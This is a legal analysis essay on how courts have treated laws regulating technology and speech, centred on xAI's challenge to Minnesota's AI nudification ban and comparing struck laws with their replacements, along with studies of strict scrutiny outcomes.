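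Three women had testified that a man they knew and trusted used family and social media photographs to make pornographic images of them. One, Jessica Guistolise, said he had done the same to more than 80 other women. Another, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt while helping to identify and notify the other women.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who controls a website, app, program or other service to let a user "nudify" an image or video, or to do it for the user. It also forbids advertising such a service. An image counts if it meets two conditions:

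- It shows an "intimate part" of an identifiable person that the original did not show.
- It is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" that the body part belongs to that person.

The definition of "intimate part" includes "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026). The bill as introduced, the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota House Bill HF1606 Latest Draft* (2025), used the definition in a civil statute on intimate deepfakes. A Minnesota House committee amended the bill to use the definition in the state's law on sex crimes instead. That law uses the definition partly to specify where one person may not touch another. People often show their inner thighs at the beach, so a list suited to touching covers many more pictures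 than a definition of nudity would.

The statute's silences are just as important:

- **Consent.** The text does not mention it. If a woman uploads a picture of herself and asks an app to undress it, the company breaks the law.
- **Knowledge and intent.** The text requires neither. A company can be liable even if it forbids nudification and a user gets past its filters.
- **Purpose.** There is no exception for medicine, art, journalism or politics.

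The law does exempt services that require a user's "technical skill", meaning a substantial use of individual skill and judgment to control the result. The exemption probably protects ordinary photo editors such as Photoshop. It also protects the software a skilled abuser uses, even though his picture may harm the victim as much as one an app makes in seconds.

A person in a nudified picture can sue for up to three times actual damages, plus punitive damages. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Money from these penalties goes to an account for crime victims (Davis and Pampuch, 2026, *Act Summary*). The statute leaves Section 230 unchanged, which may help it avoid the conflict that defeated AB 2655.

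### What did xAI argue?

xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. The image generator of its chatbot Grok, called Grok Imagine, lets anyone edit a photograph by typing a request. The company did not dispute that Minnesota may forbid people to distribute fake nude images of others without their consent. It argued that the law was overbroad and content-based because it also banned many lawful pictures.

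One of xAI's examples was an AI-generated picture of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, according to TechSpot. xAI also objected that the law had no safe harbor, which would protect companies that make honest efforts to stop misuse.

The company's lawyers calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 prohibited images could owe "an eye-popping $50 billion", as the Washington Examiner's *Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over nation’s first AI ‘nudification’ law* (2026) reported. That figure assumes the maximum penalty of $500,000 for each image, but a court could impose much less. The penalty also applies to each access, download or use, not to each image. If one user makes ten images in a single visit, the state might count one violation or ten. The example ban's penalty "per imitation" has the same problem.

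### How did Minnesota defend the law?

Minnesota argued mainly that its law regulates a tool, not speech. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) compares nudification software to lock picks. A burglar may use lock picks to break into a bookstore, the state reasoned, but selling them has nothing to do with the right to read. The state added that any pictures are the users' speech, and that xAI cannot argue on behalf of users whose conduct it forbids in its own terms of service.

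The table sets out how the state answered xAI's more specific objections.

| xAI's objection | Minnesota's answer |
|---|---|
| The law covers body parts that people show in public | People choose what to show, and a fake picture takes away that choice |
| It covers satire and art | Satire is not realistic enough to count, and artists can use software that requires skill |
| It covers people who consent | They can take a real nude photograph |
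| It punishes companies that forbid nudification | xAI can identify illegal uses but has failed to stop them |
| Other laws already deal with these images | Those laws apply only after the harm, and more than half of victims do not know who made the image |

The last answer is the most convincing because the state had evidence for it. One study estimated that a new Grok editing feature produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. "Sexualized" is broader than the law's definition, so the number of violations would have been lower. But xAI itself reported suspending more than 50,000 accounts and sending more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026. Minnesota argued that existing laws had not prevented any of this, and that they dealt with the harm without stopping it at its source.

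Minnesota conceded that its law covers some images of body parts that people show in public. It wrote that the law would not cover a photograph of a competitive swimmer in a Speedo, but would cover a picture in which software puts a fully clothed person into one. The dignity argument may justify that rule for a private person, but it is much weaker for a politician, and the statute treats the two alike.

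The state's answers on satire are hard to reconcile. It first told xAI that a satirist could make an image of a shirtless strongman in Photoshop, which suggests that the law would forbid making it with Grok. It then said that the law "fully exempts parody and satire" because nobody could reasonably mistake parody for fact. The California case shows that people do mistake it, at least when the parody uses a realistic voice.

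Telling consenting adults to take a real photograph also does not answer the whole objection. An actress may want a synthetic nude scene because she does not want to undress on set. The skill exemption might cover a studio's effects artists, but not an app that does the same work automatically.

These problems may not be enough for xAI to win a facial challenge. Minnesota pointed out that xAI gave figures for illegal images but none for the lawful images the law would prevent, which makes the comparison that *Moody* requires hard. xAI could reply that the law applies to a tool only because of what its pictures show, so a court should use strict scrutiny. The state could also ask the Minnesota Supreme Court for a limiting construction of "intimate part", and it suggested that the federal court refer the question there.

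### What have the courts decided about it?

So far, judges have ruled only on whether Minnesota may enforce the law while the case continues.

On July 31, the day before the law took effect, Judge Donovan Frank refused to issue an emergency order. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and the judge thought the delay suggested that the harm was not immediate. He held a hearing on August 19. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department supported xAI.

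Frank refused a preliminary injunction on September 4. He wrote that xAI would have acted sooner if it had really feared irreparable harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state. AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win the case.

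Courts often treat even a short loss of free speech as irreparable harm, but the Eighth Circuit is stricter, which may explain the refusal. In *Maixner v. Eidsness*, a 2026 case that Minnesota cited, a trial judge found that the challengers were likely to win on free speech and presumed that they met the other requirements for an injunction. The Eighth Circuit reversed because the judge should have examined irreparable harm separately.

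xAI appealed on the same day that Frank ruled. It disputed that it had delayed, and it said that Grok Imagine had "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit suspended the law during the appeal, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

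The judges may have thought that the law was overbroad, or that the potential penalties were so large that xAI needed protection in the meantime. They may also have disagreed with Frank about the delay. Eight months earlier, the same court had counted a 16-month delay against the challengers of Minnesota's election law, but xAI had waited less than three months.

The appeal was still undecided in early November, when Kosseff (2026) wrote about it in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, and no court had ruled on whether the law is constitutional. Kosseff focuses on strict liability and suggests that the case may settle what state of mind the First Amendment requires before a state can hold an AI company liable. Levy and Ortutay report that Texas took a different approach in 2025. It holds the owner of a website or app liable if the owner knew that the person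 depicted had not consented, or fails to remove an image promptly after someone reports it. Other states could still regulate these tools by adding a similar requirement if the Eighth Circuit decides the case on state of mind, but that might not be enough if the court decides that the tools themselves are protected.

### Prediction markets and federal law

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a team winning a match or a candidate winning an election. If a contract that pays $1 costs 60 cents, that implies traders think the event has about a 60 percent chance of happening. Critics regard these markets as gambling. The companies that run them say the markets are financial exchanges under the authority of a federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

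Minnesota banned prediction markets in 2026, in a law due to take effect on August 1, the same day as the nudification law. Challengers acted much faster than xAI did, filing three lawsuits between May 19 and June 3, including one by the United States. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cited those lawsuits to show how promptly xAI could have acted. On July 27, a federal judge suspended the ban because federal law probably preempted it.

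The preemption argument rests on the Commodity Exchange Act, which gives the Commodity Futures Trading Commission exclusive authority over certain contracts traded on the exchanges it regulates. If contracts about sports or elections are among them, a state cannot ban a federally regulated exchange from offering them. States reply that Congress had in mind contracts on wheat, oil and interest rates, and never meant to displace state gambling laws.

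Courts disagree about which side is right. A court in New York reached the opposite result in the same month as the Minnesota decision. In 2025, federal judges in New Jersey and Maryland had already reached opposite results in cases brought by Kalshi, one of the largest of these exchanges.

Narrower wording might not save Minnesota's ban. Even if the legislature banned only contracts on high school sports, required proof that a company knew what it was selling, and defined every term, the law would still forbid contracts that federal law may allow. The state could avoid this conflict by exempting federally regulated exchanges, but then the law would not apply to the companies that prompted it. Only Congress, the federal commission or a higher court can fully remove the federal obstacle.

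### What can single cases show?

The detailed opinion in *Kohls v. Bonta* is useful to drafters because Judge Mendez named alternatives to the parts of the law he objected to, which included the phrase "electoral prospects", the right of any recipient to sue and the size of the label. He did not have to decide whether those alternatives were valid, so a state that adopts one could still lose. The Eighth Circuit's order in the xAI case had a greater immediate effect but offers drafters no such guidance.

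These cases are also less independent of one another than a reader might assume from their number. Mendez decided both California cases. Kohls sued in California and Minnesota, The Babylon Bee in California and Hawaii, and Elon Musk's companies once in California and twice in Minnesota. These repeat plaintiffs presumably choose to challenge laws they expect to defeat.

A single case also cannot show what would have happened to a different law. Mendez found AB 2839 invalid both because it covered too much and because it favored one viewpoint, and either finding alone might have been enough to invalidate it.

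## Struck laws compared with their replacements

Comparing a struck law with its replacement comes closest to a controlled test of wording, because both laws address the same subject. If courts strike down the first law but uphold the second, the change in wording is a plausible reason for the different outcomes.

A difference between a struck law and its replacement is only a plausible reason for the different rulings, because legislatures seldom change one thing at a time. Years also pass between the two rulings, and different judges may decide the second case under a different test.

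### Animal cruelty videos

In 1999 Congress made it a crime to create, sell or possess a "depiction of animal cruelty" for commercial gain. It wanted to stop "crush videos", in which people torture and kill small animals for viewers with a sexual fetish. Every state already banned the cruelty itself, but the videos rarely revealed who was in them, so prosecutors struggled to identify the culprits.

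Prosecutors used the law against Robert Stevens, who sold films of pit bulls fighting each other and hunting wild boar. He received a sentence of 37 months. By eight votes to one, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Stevens* (2010) held the law overbroad and identified several defects in its text:

- It covered pictures of an animal that someone intentionally "wounded" or "killed", and neither word implies cruelty.
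- The act in the picture had to be illegal, but it could be illegal for any reason. The humane slaughter of a stolen cow would qualify.
- The act only had to be illegal in the place where someone made, sold or possessed the picture. Washington, D.C., bans hunting, so a magazine that showed a lawful hunt in another state became criminal if a shop sold it there.
- An exception for works of "serious" value did not protect hunting films that people watch for fun.

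In this case the parties supplied rough figures for the overbreadth comparison. Hunting magazines alone had annual sales of about $135 million, while the government suggested that crush videos brought in about $1 million. The government promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty, but the U.S. Supreme Court refused to rely on that. This was partly because President Clinton had announced in 1999 that the law would cover only videos with a sexual appeal, and nobody thought Stevens's films fit that description. The Court left open whether Congress could ban only crush videos.

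Congress tried to do that later the same year.

| | 1999 law | 2010 law |
|---|---|---|
| Acts shown | Maiming, mutilating, torturing, wounding or killing | Crushing, burning, drowning, suffocating, impaling or otherwise seriously injuring |
| Further condition | The act is illegal where someone makes, sells or has the picture | The video is obscene |
| Who is liable | Creators, sellers and possessors who seek commercial gain | Creators and distributors, with or without commercial gain |
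| Main exceptions | Works of serious value | Hunting, fishing, trapping, slaughter for food, normal farm and veterinary practice |
| Maximum prison term | 5 years | 7 years |

The new law was not narrower in every respect. It dropped the requirement of commercial gain and raised the maximum sentence.

Its first major test came when prosecutors accused Ashley Richards and Brent Justice of filming Richards torturing and killing a kitten, a puppy and a rooster. A trial judge in Texas dismissed the crush video charges because he thought the new law still restricted protected speech. In *United States v. Richards*, Judge Higginson (2014) reversed that decision for the Fifth Circuit. He read "obscene" in its established legal sense, which covers only patently offensive sexual material that appeals to a prurient interest and lacks serious value. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, so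 a law limited to obscene videos restricts no protected speech.

Higginson also mentioned that Congress had removed "wounded" and "killed" and had exempted hunting, but he called the obscenity requirement the most important limit, so the other changes may have been unnecessary. The defendants told the court they were not claiming overbreadth, the ground on which the 1999 law was struck down. They argued instead that Congress may not single out one kind of obscenity because of its subject. They lost because the law targets the torture behind the videos, not an idea. The Fifth Circuit (2017) later upheld the convictions on all but one count.

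This comparison is the clearest because Congress answered the Court's objections almost line by line. But the new law would not cover the dogfight films for which prosecutors had charged Stevens, because they are not obscene. In 2019 Congress kept the ban on videos and also made crushing animals a federal crime in itself.

### Virtual child pornography

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban to pictures that involved no child, such as computer-generated images and films with adult actors who look young. One definition covered any picture that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Another covered material promoted in a way that "conveys the impression" that it showed a minor.

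The Supreme Court struck down both definitions in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It had earlier allowed bans on child pornography because people abuse children to make it, but nobody had abused a child to make these pictures. The 1996 Act also covered pictures that were not obscene, and the Court worried that it might cover film versions of *Romeo and Juliet*. Under the definition about promotion, a person could commit a crime by possessing an innocent film that a previous seller had advertised as child pornography.

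The challengers did not contest a separate definition covering ordinary photographs of identifiable children altered to look sexual. The Court said that those pictures affect the interests of real children. A modern deepfake of a real child is more like these altered photographs than a wholly invented picture.

Congress replaced the two invalid definitions in the PROTECT Act of 2003:

- Instead of "appears to be", the law now covers computer images that are "indistinguishable from" pictures of a real minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. It also gives many defendants a defense if they can prove that nobody used a real child.
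- Instead of banning films because of how someone had promoted them, Congress punished the promoter. It is a crime knowingly to offer or request material in a way that shows a belief that it depicts a real child in sexually explicit conduct, or that is meant to make someone else believe so. The crime also covers offers and requests for obscene pictures of minors.

The Supreme Court upheld the rule on offers and requests by seven votes to two in *United States v. Williams* (2008). Michael Williams had advertised pictures of his young daughter in an internet chat room. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect an offer to make an illegal deal, even if the seller has nothing to sell. He also relied on the word "knowingly" and read verbs such as "advertises" and "solicits" as referring to transactions. A person who discusses child pornography in general, or who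 sells an invented picture and describes it honestly, does not break the rule.

Justice David Souter objected in dissent that the government could now punish people for offering pictures that the 2002 ruling protects, if they believed or pretended that the pictures were real. His objection suggests that Congress regained some of its lost power by changing which conduct it punished, without narrowing the class of pictures.

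Only two of the nine justices had changed since 2002, and the Court applied the same overbreadth test, so the new wording explains the outcome better here than in most of the other sequences. But *Williams* did not concern the phrase "indistinguishable from", the closest substitute for the words the Court had struck down, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that change was enough to make the law constitutional.

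### Minors and online pornography

Congress and the states took almost 30 years to produce a general age rule for online pornography that the Supreme Court would accept. They passed three main versions:

1. **The Communications Decency Act of 1996** made it a crime to show minors "indecent" or "patently offensive" material online. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down these provisions. Neither term had a clear definition, and the law made no exception for works of serious value. It could have covered discussions of birth control or prison rape, and even a parent who emailed information about contraception to a 17-year-old at college. Most amateur publishers also had no affordable way to check a reader's age.
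2. **The Child Online Protection Act of 1998** applied only to commercial speech on the web. It replaced "indecent" with a definition of material "harmful to minors", which excluded anything with serious value for them. A website could defend itself by showing that it had checked ages, for example with a credit card. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Court left an injunction in place by five votes to four, because the government had not shown that filters on home computers would work less well. A trial judge struck down the law for good in 2007.
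3. **Texas's H.B. 1181 of 2023** applies to commercial websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. They must check every visitor's age. The law carries civil penalties, whereas both federal laws had threatened prison. The Supreme Court upheld the age checks in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), by six votes to three.

Each law was worded more narrowly than the last, but narrower wording alone was not enough. The 1998 law cured most of the defects that the Court had found in *Reno*, and it still failed because filters were a less restrictive alternative, not because its wording was unclear. Filters could block foreign websites that ignored American law, and adults could use an unfiltered computer without proving who they were.

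The Texas law survived partly because the Court used a different test. In 2004 it had applied strict scrutiny, so the government had to show that filters would not be enough. In 2025 Justice Clarence Thomas applied intermediate scrutiny, which did not require Texas to show this. He reasoned that a state may keep this material from minors, that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so, and that the burden on adults is only incidental. He also pointed out that the internet had changed, since many children now have it on their phones.

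The Texas case helps separate the effect of a law's wording from the effect of the standard of review, because three courts reviewed the same age checks under different standards. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked them. The Fifth Circuit applied rational-basis review and let them take effect. The Supreme Court upheld them under intermediate scrutiny. The wording did not change between rulings, so narrower drafting cannot explain the different results.

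Thomas distinguished the earlier cases, saying that the two federal laws had worked more like outright bans on material that adults may see. In *Netchoice stories*, Masnick and Gellis take the critics' view that the Court was "effectively overturning" those cases. Justice Elena Kagan took a more moderate position in her dissent. She would have applied strict scrutiny, but she accepted that the Texas law might pass if the state had no less restrictive way to protect children. If she was right, the drafting might have been good enough under the old test too, but that remains unknown because the majority did not apply it.

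### TikTok

Montana and Congress both passed laws against TikTok, the video app then controlled by the Chinese company ByteDance. Courts blocked Montana's ban and upheld the federal one, but legislators can learn little about wording from comparing the two.

Montana's 2023 law banned TikTok from operating in the state and app stores from offering it there, with a penalty of $10,000 for each violation. TikTok and a group of its users sued. In *Alario v. Knudsen* (2023), federal judge Donald Molloy issued a preliminary injunction a month before the law was due to take effect. He found that the law probably violated the First Amendment, even under intermediate scrutiny, and probably intruded on the federal government's power over foreign affairs and foreign commerce.

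The federal law of April 2024 prohibited app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok in the United States after January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), two days before that deadline. The Court assumed that the law restricted speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It found that the law burdened no more speech than the government needed to stop China from collecting data on some 170 million American users.

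Both the federal law and Montana's law let TikTok avoid a ban by changing owners. The federal option of a sale turned a ban on an app into a condition on who may own it, and the Court relied on that feature. Montana's law would have become void if TikTok had been acquired by a company from a country that the US government does not list as a foreign adversary. The option of a sale therefore does not fully explain why the federal law survived, and the two laws differed more in other ways.

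| Factor | Montana | Congress | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A state may not conduct its own foreign policy | National security and foreign commerce are federal subjects | Large |
| Record | Little evidence that a state ban was needed to protect residents' data | Years of talks with ByteDance about security measures that officials judged inadequate | Probably large under the speech test |
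| Wording | Ban that ends on a suitable sale | Ban unless a suitable sale takes place | Small |

If Montana had copied the federal law word for word, a court could still have blocked the copy solely because the state lacks authority over foreign affairs. If Congress had passed Montana's text, the argument about state power would have disappeared, and the case would have depended on the record. Courts tend to defer to Congress on national security, and the record in the federal case gave them much more to defer to. The Supreme Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow and depended on TikTok's size and on foreign control of sensitive data, so a legislature could not easily use it to defend a ban on another app.

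### Intimate images shared without consent

Many states have made it a crime to share a sexual picture of someone without their consent. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota all upheld such laws between 2018 and 2020. None of these laws replaced a statute that the same court had struck down, so the comparison here is between states. It helps show which limits a law may not need.

 

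In the Vermont case, *State v. VanBuren*, prosecutors charged Rebekah VanBuren with publicly posting nude pictures of another woman on Facebook. The woman had sent the pictures to a man, and VanBuren found them in his account. In the Illinois case, *People v. Austin*, Bethany Austin sent relatives and friends nude pictures of a neighbor to explain why her engagement had ended. In *State v. Casillas*, Michael Casillas used a former girlfriend's passwords to obtain a sexual video of her, then sent it to 44 people and posted it online.

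| Element | Vermont | Illinois | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No consent to sharing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expectation of privacy | Yes, partly through the court's reading | Yes | Yes |
| Intent to harm | Yes | No | No |
| Exceptions, for example for public interest or police work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the court applied | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |

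Vermont's court found the state's law narrow partly because it required intent to harm, harass or coerce. Minnesota's law passed the same test, strict scrutiny, without that requirement, so intent to harm is apparently not essential. Dissenting judges in Illinois disagreed and would have struck down their state's law under strict scrutiny because it could punish someone who, like Austin, might have had no malicious purpose.

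All three courts relied on the combination of an identifiable person, no consent and an expectation of privacy. The privacy element decided the Vermont case. The court upheld the law but ended the prosecution of VanBuren because the state had not shown that the woman in the pictures could reasonably expect the man who had them to keep them private.

It is less clear whether these rulings would protect a law against fake images. Unlike a genuine picture, a fake one reveals nothing private, so a state would have to rely more on protecting the victim's dignity and reputation. Minnesota's nudification ban also does not require non-consent or knowledge, two requirements that helped the state's older law survive.

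### Arkansas rewrote its social media law and lost again

Arkansas's Act 689 of 2023 required large social media platforms to check the age of every account holder in the state and to get a parent's consent before a minor could open an account. Judge Brooks (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Griffin*, struck it down permanently on March 31, 2025. He accepted that social media can harm minors, but he found defects in almost every part of the law:

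- **Definitions.** A company was covered if it let people create profiles "for the primary purpose of interacting socially". The law did not specify whether the user's purpose or the company's counted.
- **Exemptions.** Some exemptions depended on content, such as news, sports or games, which led Brooks to apply strict scrutiny.
- **Gaps.** The law covered Nextdoor, which had reported one suspected case of child sexual exploitation in 2022. It exempted Google, WhatsApp, Omegle and Snapchat, which had the third to sixth highest numbers of reports.
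- **Reach.** The law put a barrier in front of whole platforms and not just the content or features that worried the state. Once a parent agreed, it gave the child no further protection.

The exploitation figures are imperfect because, as Brooks noted, they do not adjust for the number of users. The vagueness finding has better support. The state's lawyer said Snapchat was exempt, while the state's expert and one of the law's sponsors said it was covered. Brooks also listed milder measures, such as telling parents about the controls that phones, browsers and internet providers already offer.

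Arkansas enacted two more laws within three months of the ruling. One of them, Act 901 of 2025, focused on harm instead. It barred platforms from using any "design, algorithm, or feature" that they knew, or should have known, caused "a user" to buy illegal drugs, develop an eating disorder, attempt or die by suicide, or become addicted to the platform, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas' *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Axios' *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026) reports that parents could sue, and NetChoice puts the penalty at $10,000 per violation.

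The court blocked Act 901 on December 15, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that the court found the law probably overbroad. The law listed specific harms but did not limit the speech that might lead to them. A platform that recommends recipes, fashion photographs or songs about drugs cannot easily tell which of its millions of users will react badly. The words "a child" in California's children's code created a similar problem.

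Act 900 of 2025 revised Act 689, whose definitions had left companies unsure whether the law applied to them. Among other things, the new act prohibited practices that "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors, a phrase that left companies unsure which practices they had to stop. The court blocked Act 900 on April 20, 2026. Axios reports that the court considered the phrase probably vague.

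Arkansas has appealed all of these rulings to the Eighth Circuit. The parties finished their briefs on Act 689 in February 2026, according to NetChoice's timeline. In the case about the two 2025 laws, the Arkansas Attorney General filed the *Defendants-Appellants' Opening Brief* (2026) in August, and MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) shows that NetChoice was still fighting the laws in the Eighth Circuit on October 20. The rulings on those two laws are preliminary, so only Act 689 has lost after a full decision by the trial court.

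Arkansas is a useful comparison because Brooks handled both lawsuits, so a change of judge cannot explain the results. But the repeated losses also reflect one judge's view of the law, and other courts have recently ruled more favorably on similar statutes. In June 2026 a divided Sixth Circuit panel ruled for Ohio, which requires parental consent for users under 16. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026) reports that the panel rejected NetChoice's vagueness claim and held that the group could not sue on behalf of children. Ohio still could not enforce its law in August, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026).

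In October the Eleventh Circuit lifted injunctions against two more states' laws, Florida's limits on children's use of social media (Law360, *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*) and Georgia's age checks (Law360, *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*). If the Eighth Circuit takes the same view, Act 689 could take effect for the first time with its text unchanged.

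### Edits and outcomes

The table leaves out the intimate-image laws because they did not replace struck laws.

| Replacement | Main edit | What else changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal crush videos, 2010 | Required obscenity, removed "wounded" and "killed", exempted hunting | A lower court decided, and the defendants did not claim overbreadth | Upheld, 2014 |
| Child pornography offers, 2003 | Punished the offer or request, not the picture | Two new justices | Upheld, 2008 |
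| Online pornography, 1998 | Narrower definition, commercial websites only | Filters offered an alternative | Injunction upheld, 2004 |
| Online pornography, Texas, 2023 | Covered only sites with over a third harmful material, required age checks | Easier test, new technology, most justices new | Upheld, 2025 |
| TikTok, federal law, 2024 | Few important changes | Federal authority, stronger record | Upheld, 2025 |
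| Arkansas Act 901, 2025 | Listed harms instead of requiring age checks | Same judge | Blocked for now, 2025 |
| Arkansas Act 900, 2025 | Banned practices that "evoke" addiction | Same judge | Blocked for now, 2026 |

The two replacements that benefited most from their wording covered speech that the First Amendment already left unprotected. The animal cruelty law was limited to obscenity, and the child pornography law to offers of illegal material. Arkansas instead named the results it wanted to prevent. The 1998 pornography law used a narrower definition but did not overcome the argument about filters. These examples are consistent with the idea that the kind of change a legislature makes matters more than how much text it removes.

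Seven replacements are too few to establish it, and they are not a random sample. They come from disputes important enough for a legislature to try again and for somebody to sue again. The comparison leaves out legislatures that gave up after losing and narrow replacements that nobody challenged, so rewriting could look more or less successful than it is.

Judges can also disagree about an unchanged text. A Minnesota appeals court struck down the state's intimate-image law in 2019, and the state's supreme court upheld it a year later. Texas's age-check law also lost in a lower court and then won on appeal. When a court strikes down one law and later upholds its replacement, the different outcomes may therefore be partly due to which judges heard each case.

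## Counts, surveys and experiments

Comparing a law that courts struck down with its replacement involves only a few laws and judges. Counting hundreds of rulings reduces the influence of any single ruling and can show how often laws fail under a given test, but it is less useful for explaining why they fail.

### How many laws survive strict scrutiny?

In 1972 the legal scholar Gerald Gunther called strict scrutiny "fatal in fact", a phrase lawyers still repeat. Winkler (2006) tested the claim in *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact*. He and his assistants read more than 4,000 opinions that federal courts published between 1990 and 2003, and found 459 final rulings that applied strict scrutiny. Judges upheld the law in 137 of them, or 30 percent.

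Laws survived least often in free speech cases (22 percent) and most often in religious liberty cases (59 percent). The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny only 12 times in those years and upheld just one law before 2002. Its famous cases alone therefore make the test look harder to pass than it was in the lower courts.

The table shows some of the results for speech restrictions.

| Speech restrictions | Rulings | Laws upheld |
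|---|---|---|
| All | 222 | 22% |
| Federal | 37 | 59% |
| State | 114 | 21% |
| Local | 70 | 4% |
| Campaign speech | 82 | 24% |
| Indecency | 15 | 33% |
| Signs | 18 | 0% |

The gap between federal and state laws fits the TikTok cases, in which Congress won and Montana lost. Part of the gap arises because cities pass many sign rules and Congress does not. But Winkler also found a gap among laws of the same type. For example, every federal campaign speech law survived, while most state ones were struck down. He could not tell whether judges trust Congress more or Congress writes better laws. The party of the president who appointed a judge made no statistically significant difference in speech cases.

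These figures are a poor guide to how an AI law would fare in court today. The survival rate was already falling, from just over 40 percent in 1990–1992 to 20 percent in 2001–2003. In *Applying Strict Scrutiny*, Wolanek and Liu (2017) provide a newer count that covers 25 years but only religious exercise cases. They report that governments won most of these cases in Winkler's period but that claimants now win a large percentage of them. They doubt that claimants will keep winning at this rate.

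Winkler also counted only cases in which the judge chose strict scrutiny. The Texas age-check law that the Supreme Court upheld in 2025 would not be counted, because the Court applied an easier test. For comparison, Winkler cites Robert Farrell's finding that the Supreme Court struck down 10 percent of the laws it reviewed under the rational-basis test between 1973 and 1996. The two counts cover different laws, but the contrast suggests that a law's survival can depend heavily on which test the court chooses.

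### Did the laws fail because they were too broad?

Winkler's best evidence on breadth comes from the 62 campaign speech laws that courts struck down. In 57 of those cases, the court explained its reasoning well enough to classify. In 47 of the 57, or 82 percent, the court accepted that the law's purpose was compelling but found that the law did not fit that purpose closely enough. This matches the many opinions in which judges accepted a state's aim and then listed less restrictive ways to achieve it.

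A law can also fit badly because it covers too little. California's ban on selling violent video games to minors fit badly partly because it didn't cover violent books and cartoons. So the share of campaign laws that failed mainly because they covered too much is probably below 82 percent.

Sign rules failed for a different reason. In 14 of the 18 cases, the court held that the town's purpose, such as keeping the streets attractive, was not compelling, so a narrower rule with the same purpose would have failed too.

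In Winkler's figures, courts upheld 41 percent of the 17 campaign rules that required disclosure, but none of the four that limited spending. This rough comparison supports the view that a duty to disclose is easier to defend than a harsher rule that limits the speech itself, though the numbers are small and the laws differed in other ways.

### At which step do Canadian laws fail?

Canadian opinions are easier to classify because the *Oakes* test requires judges to consider a law's aim, suitability, necessity and fair balance in turn. In *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence*, Grimm (2007) observed that most Canadian laws that fail the test do so at the necessity step, while in Germany the final balancing step matters more.

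*Proportionality in Action* (2020), a comparative study of court rulings, also found that necessity is the main obstacle in Canada. About half the time, the Supreme Court of Canada does not go on to the balancing step. When a law fails one of the first two steps, the Court almost always continues to necessity and finds that the law fails there too. Some of the laws that failed necessity would therefore have been struck down anyway, and narrower versions might not have survived either.

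Moore (2023) argues that the necessity step is virtually impossible to satisfy when judges apply it strictly, so they sometimes relax it, and nobody can be sure which standard they will use. A law may therefore fail this step because it was too broad, or only because the judges chose the strict standard.

Governments won the overwhelming majority of the constitutional challenges counted in *Measuring Judicial Activism on the Supreme Court of Canada* (Choudhry and Hunter, 2003). The paper tested a Newfoundland judge's 2002 accusation that the Court was intruding on policy. One of his examples was the Court's ruling against the tobacco advertising ban, a famous case but not a typical one. Governments lost more often when they had to justify a limit on a right, but even then the result depended heavily on how the constitution defined that right.

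Speech laws survive court challenges comparatively well in Canada. In 249 rulings on legislation from 1984 to 2023, the Supreme Court was more likely to find a limit on free expression than on other rights, but also more likely to accept that limit as justified. In Winkler's American data, speech laws were upheld least often.

### How can most challenged laws fail if most laws survive?

All these studies count only laws that somebody challenged. People rarely spend money challenging a law that looks sound, so the laws that reach court are weaker than average. Choudhry and Hunter warn that this selection could distort their results.

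An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose states pass 200 technology laws, 50 broad bans and 150 narrower rules, and companies sue only over the laws they expect to defeat.

| | Broad bans | Narrower rules | All laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Challenged | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Struck down | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Failure rate among challenged laws | 70% | 60% | 68% |
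| Failure rate among all laws | 28% | 2% | 8.5% |

Courts struck down fewer than one in ten of the technology laws, and a broad ban was 14 times as likely to be struck down as a narrower rule. Someone who counted only court rulings would conclude that about two-thirds of the laws fail and that breadth hardly matters. With other numbers, looking only at laws that reached a ruling could instead exaggerate the effect of breadth.

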